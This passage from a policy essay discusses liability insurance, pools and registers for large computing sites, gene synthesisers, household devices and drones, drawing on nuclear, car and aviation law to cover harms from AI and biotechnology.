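Buterin singled out computing and biology, and the rules for dangerous machines fit large computing sites fairly well. A legislature could require the operator of a site above a certain size to have insurance, make the insurer pay victims first, and let it then claim from the developer of the AI or from a tenant whose weak password let the AI in. Like the British rule for cars, this would give victims one simple claim and leave the companies to argue about blame afterwards. It would be better than nuclear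 channelling, which would protect the developer even though the developer may be more responsible than anyone else.

The operator could have the Rome Convention's defence, which would require it to prove that it took due care. A small firm with two AI servers may keep poor records, so the victim should have to prove that the firm was careless.

A liability pool like the American nuclear industry's would suit computing companies particularly well. If 100 operators each promised up to $100 million after a catastrophe, the pool could pay up to $10 billion, and each operator would have a reason to object if another allowed unknown models on its servers. This arrangement suits smaller operators less well because they might be unable to pay, so they would need insurers to guarantee their contributions. The pool would also need a regulator to decide who belongs to it.

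Buterin wanted to avoid licensing bodies, but victims in Britain can find an insured defendant largely because the country licenses its nuclear plants and registers its cars and aircraft. The difficulty is greater for gene synthesisers. Most countries do not license their owners, so a legislature would have to create a register before it could require insurance.

It would also have to decide how much insurance is enough. A pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, many times the American nuclear pool, and no laboratory could buy cover for more than a tiny part of that. Nuclear law allows a similar gap because governments pay beyond the cap. Insurance of a few million dollars might still be worthwhile for a laboratory because the insurer would ask whether the synthesiser was connected to the internet. But most of the compensation would have to come from public money, and a rule to keep the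 machine offline would probably prevent more harm than the threat of damages.

Registration, insurance and inspection would cost too much for household cameras and routers. In the earlier example, a camera caused $2 of expected harm to other people, so a policy that cost $10 to issue would cost five times the harm it covered. A register of every camera would also cost money, and people would have to update it whenever they sold, gave away or discarded one. No insurer would inspect a camera for a $2 premium. Home insurance could include the cover automatically, but, like a flat charge on new devices, this would not reward owners for taking care.

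The line is slightly different for household machines that can injure people. Hobby drones and heavy walking robots are expensive enough that owners would notice the cost of registration and insurance but not be put off by it, and Germany already requires hobby drone pilots to have insurance. The owner's duty should still depend on who controls the software. If the maker runs the servers that steer the machine, as DJI did, the maker's insurer should pay.
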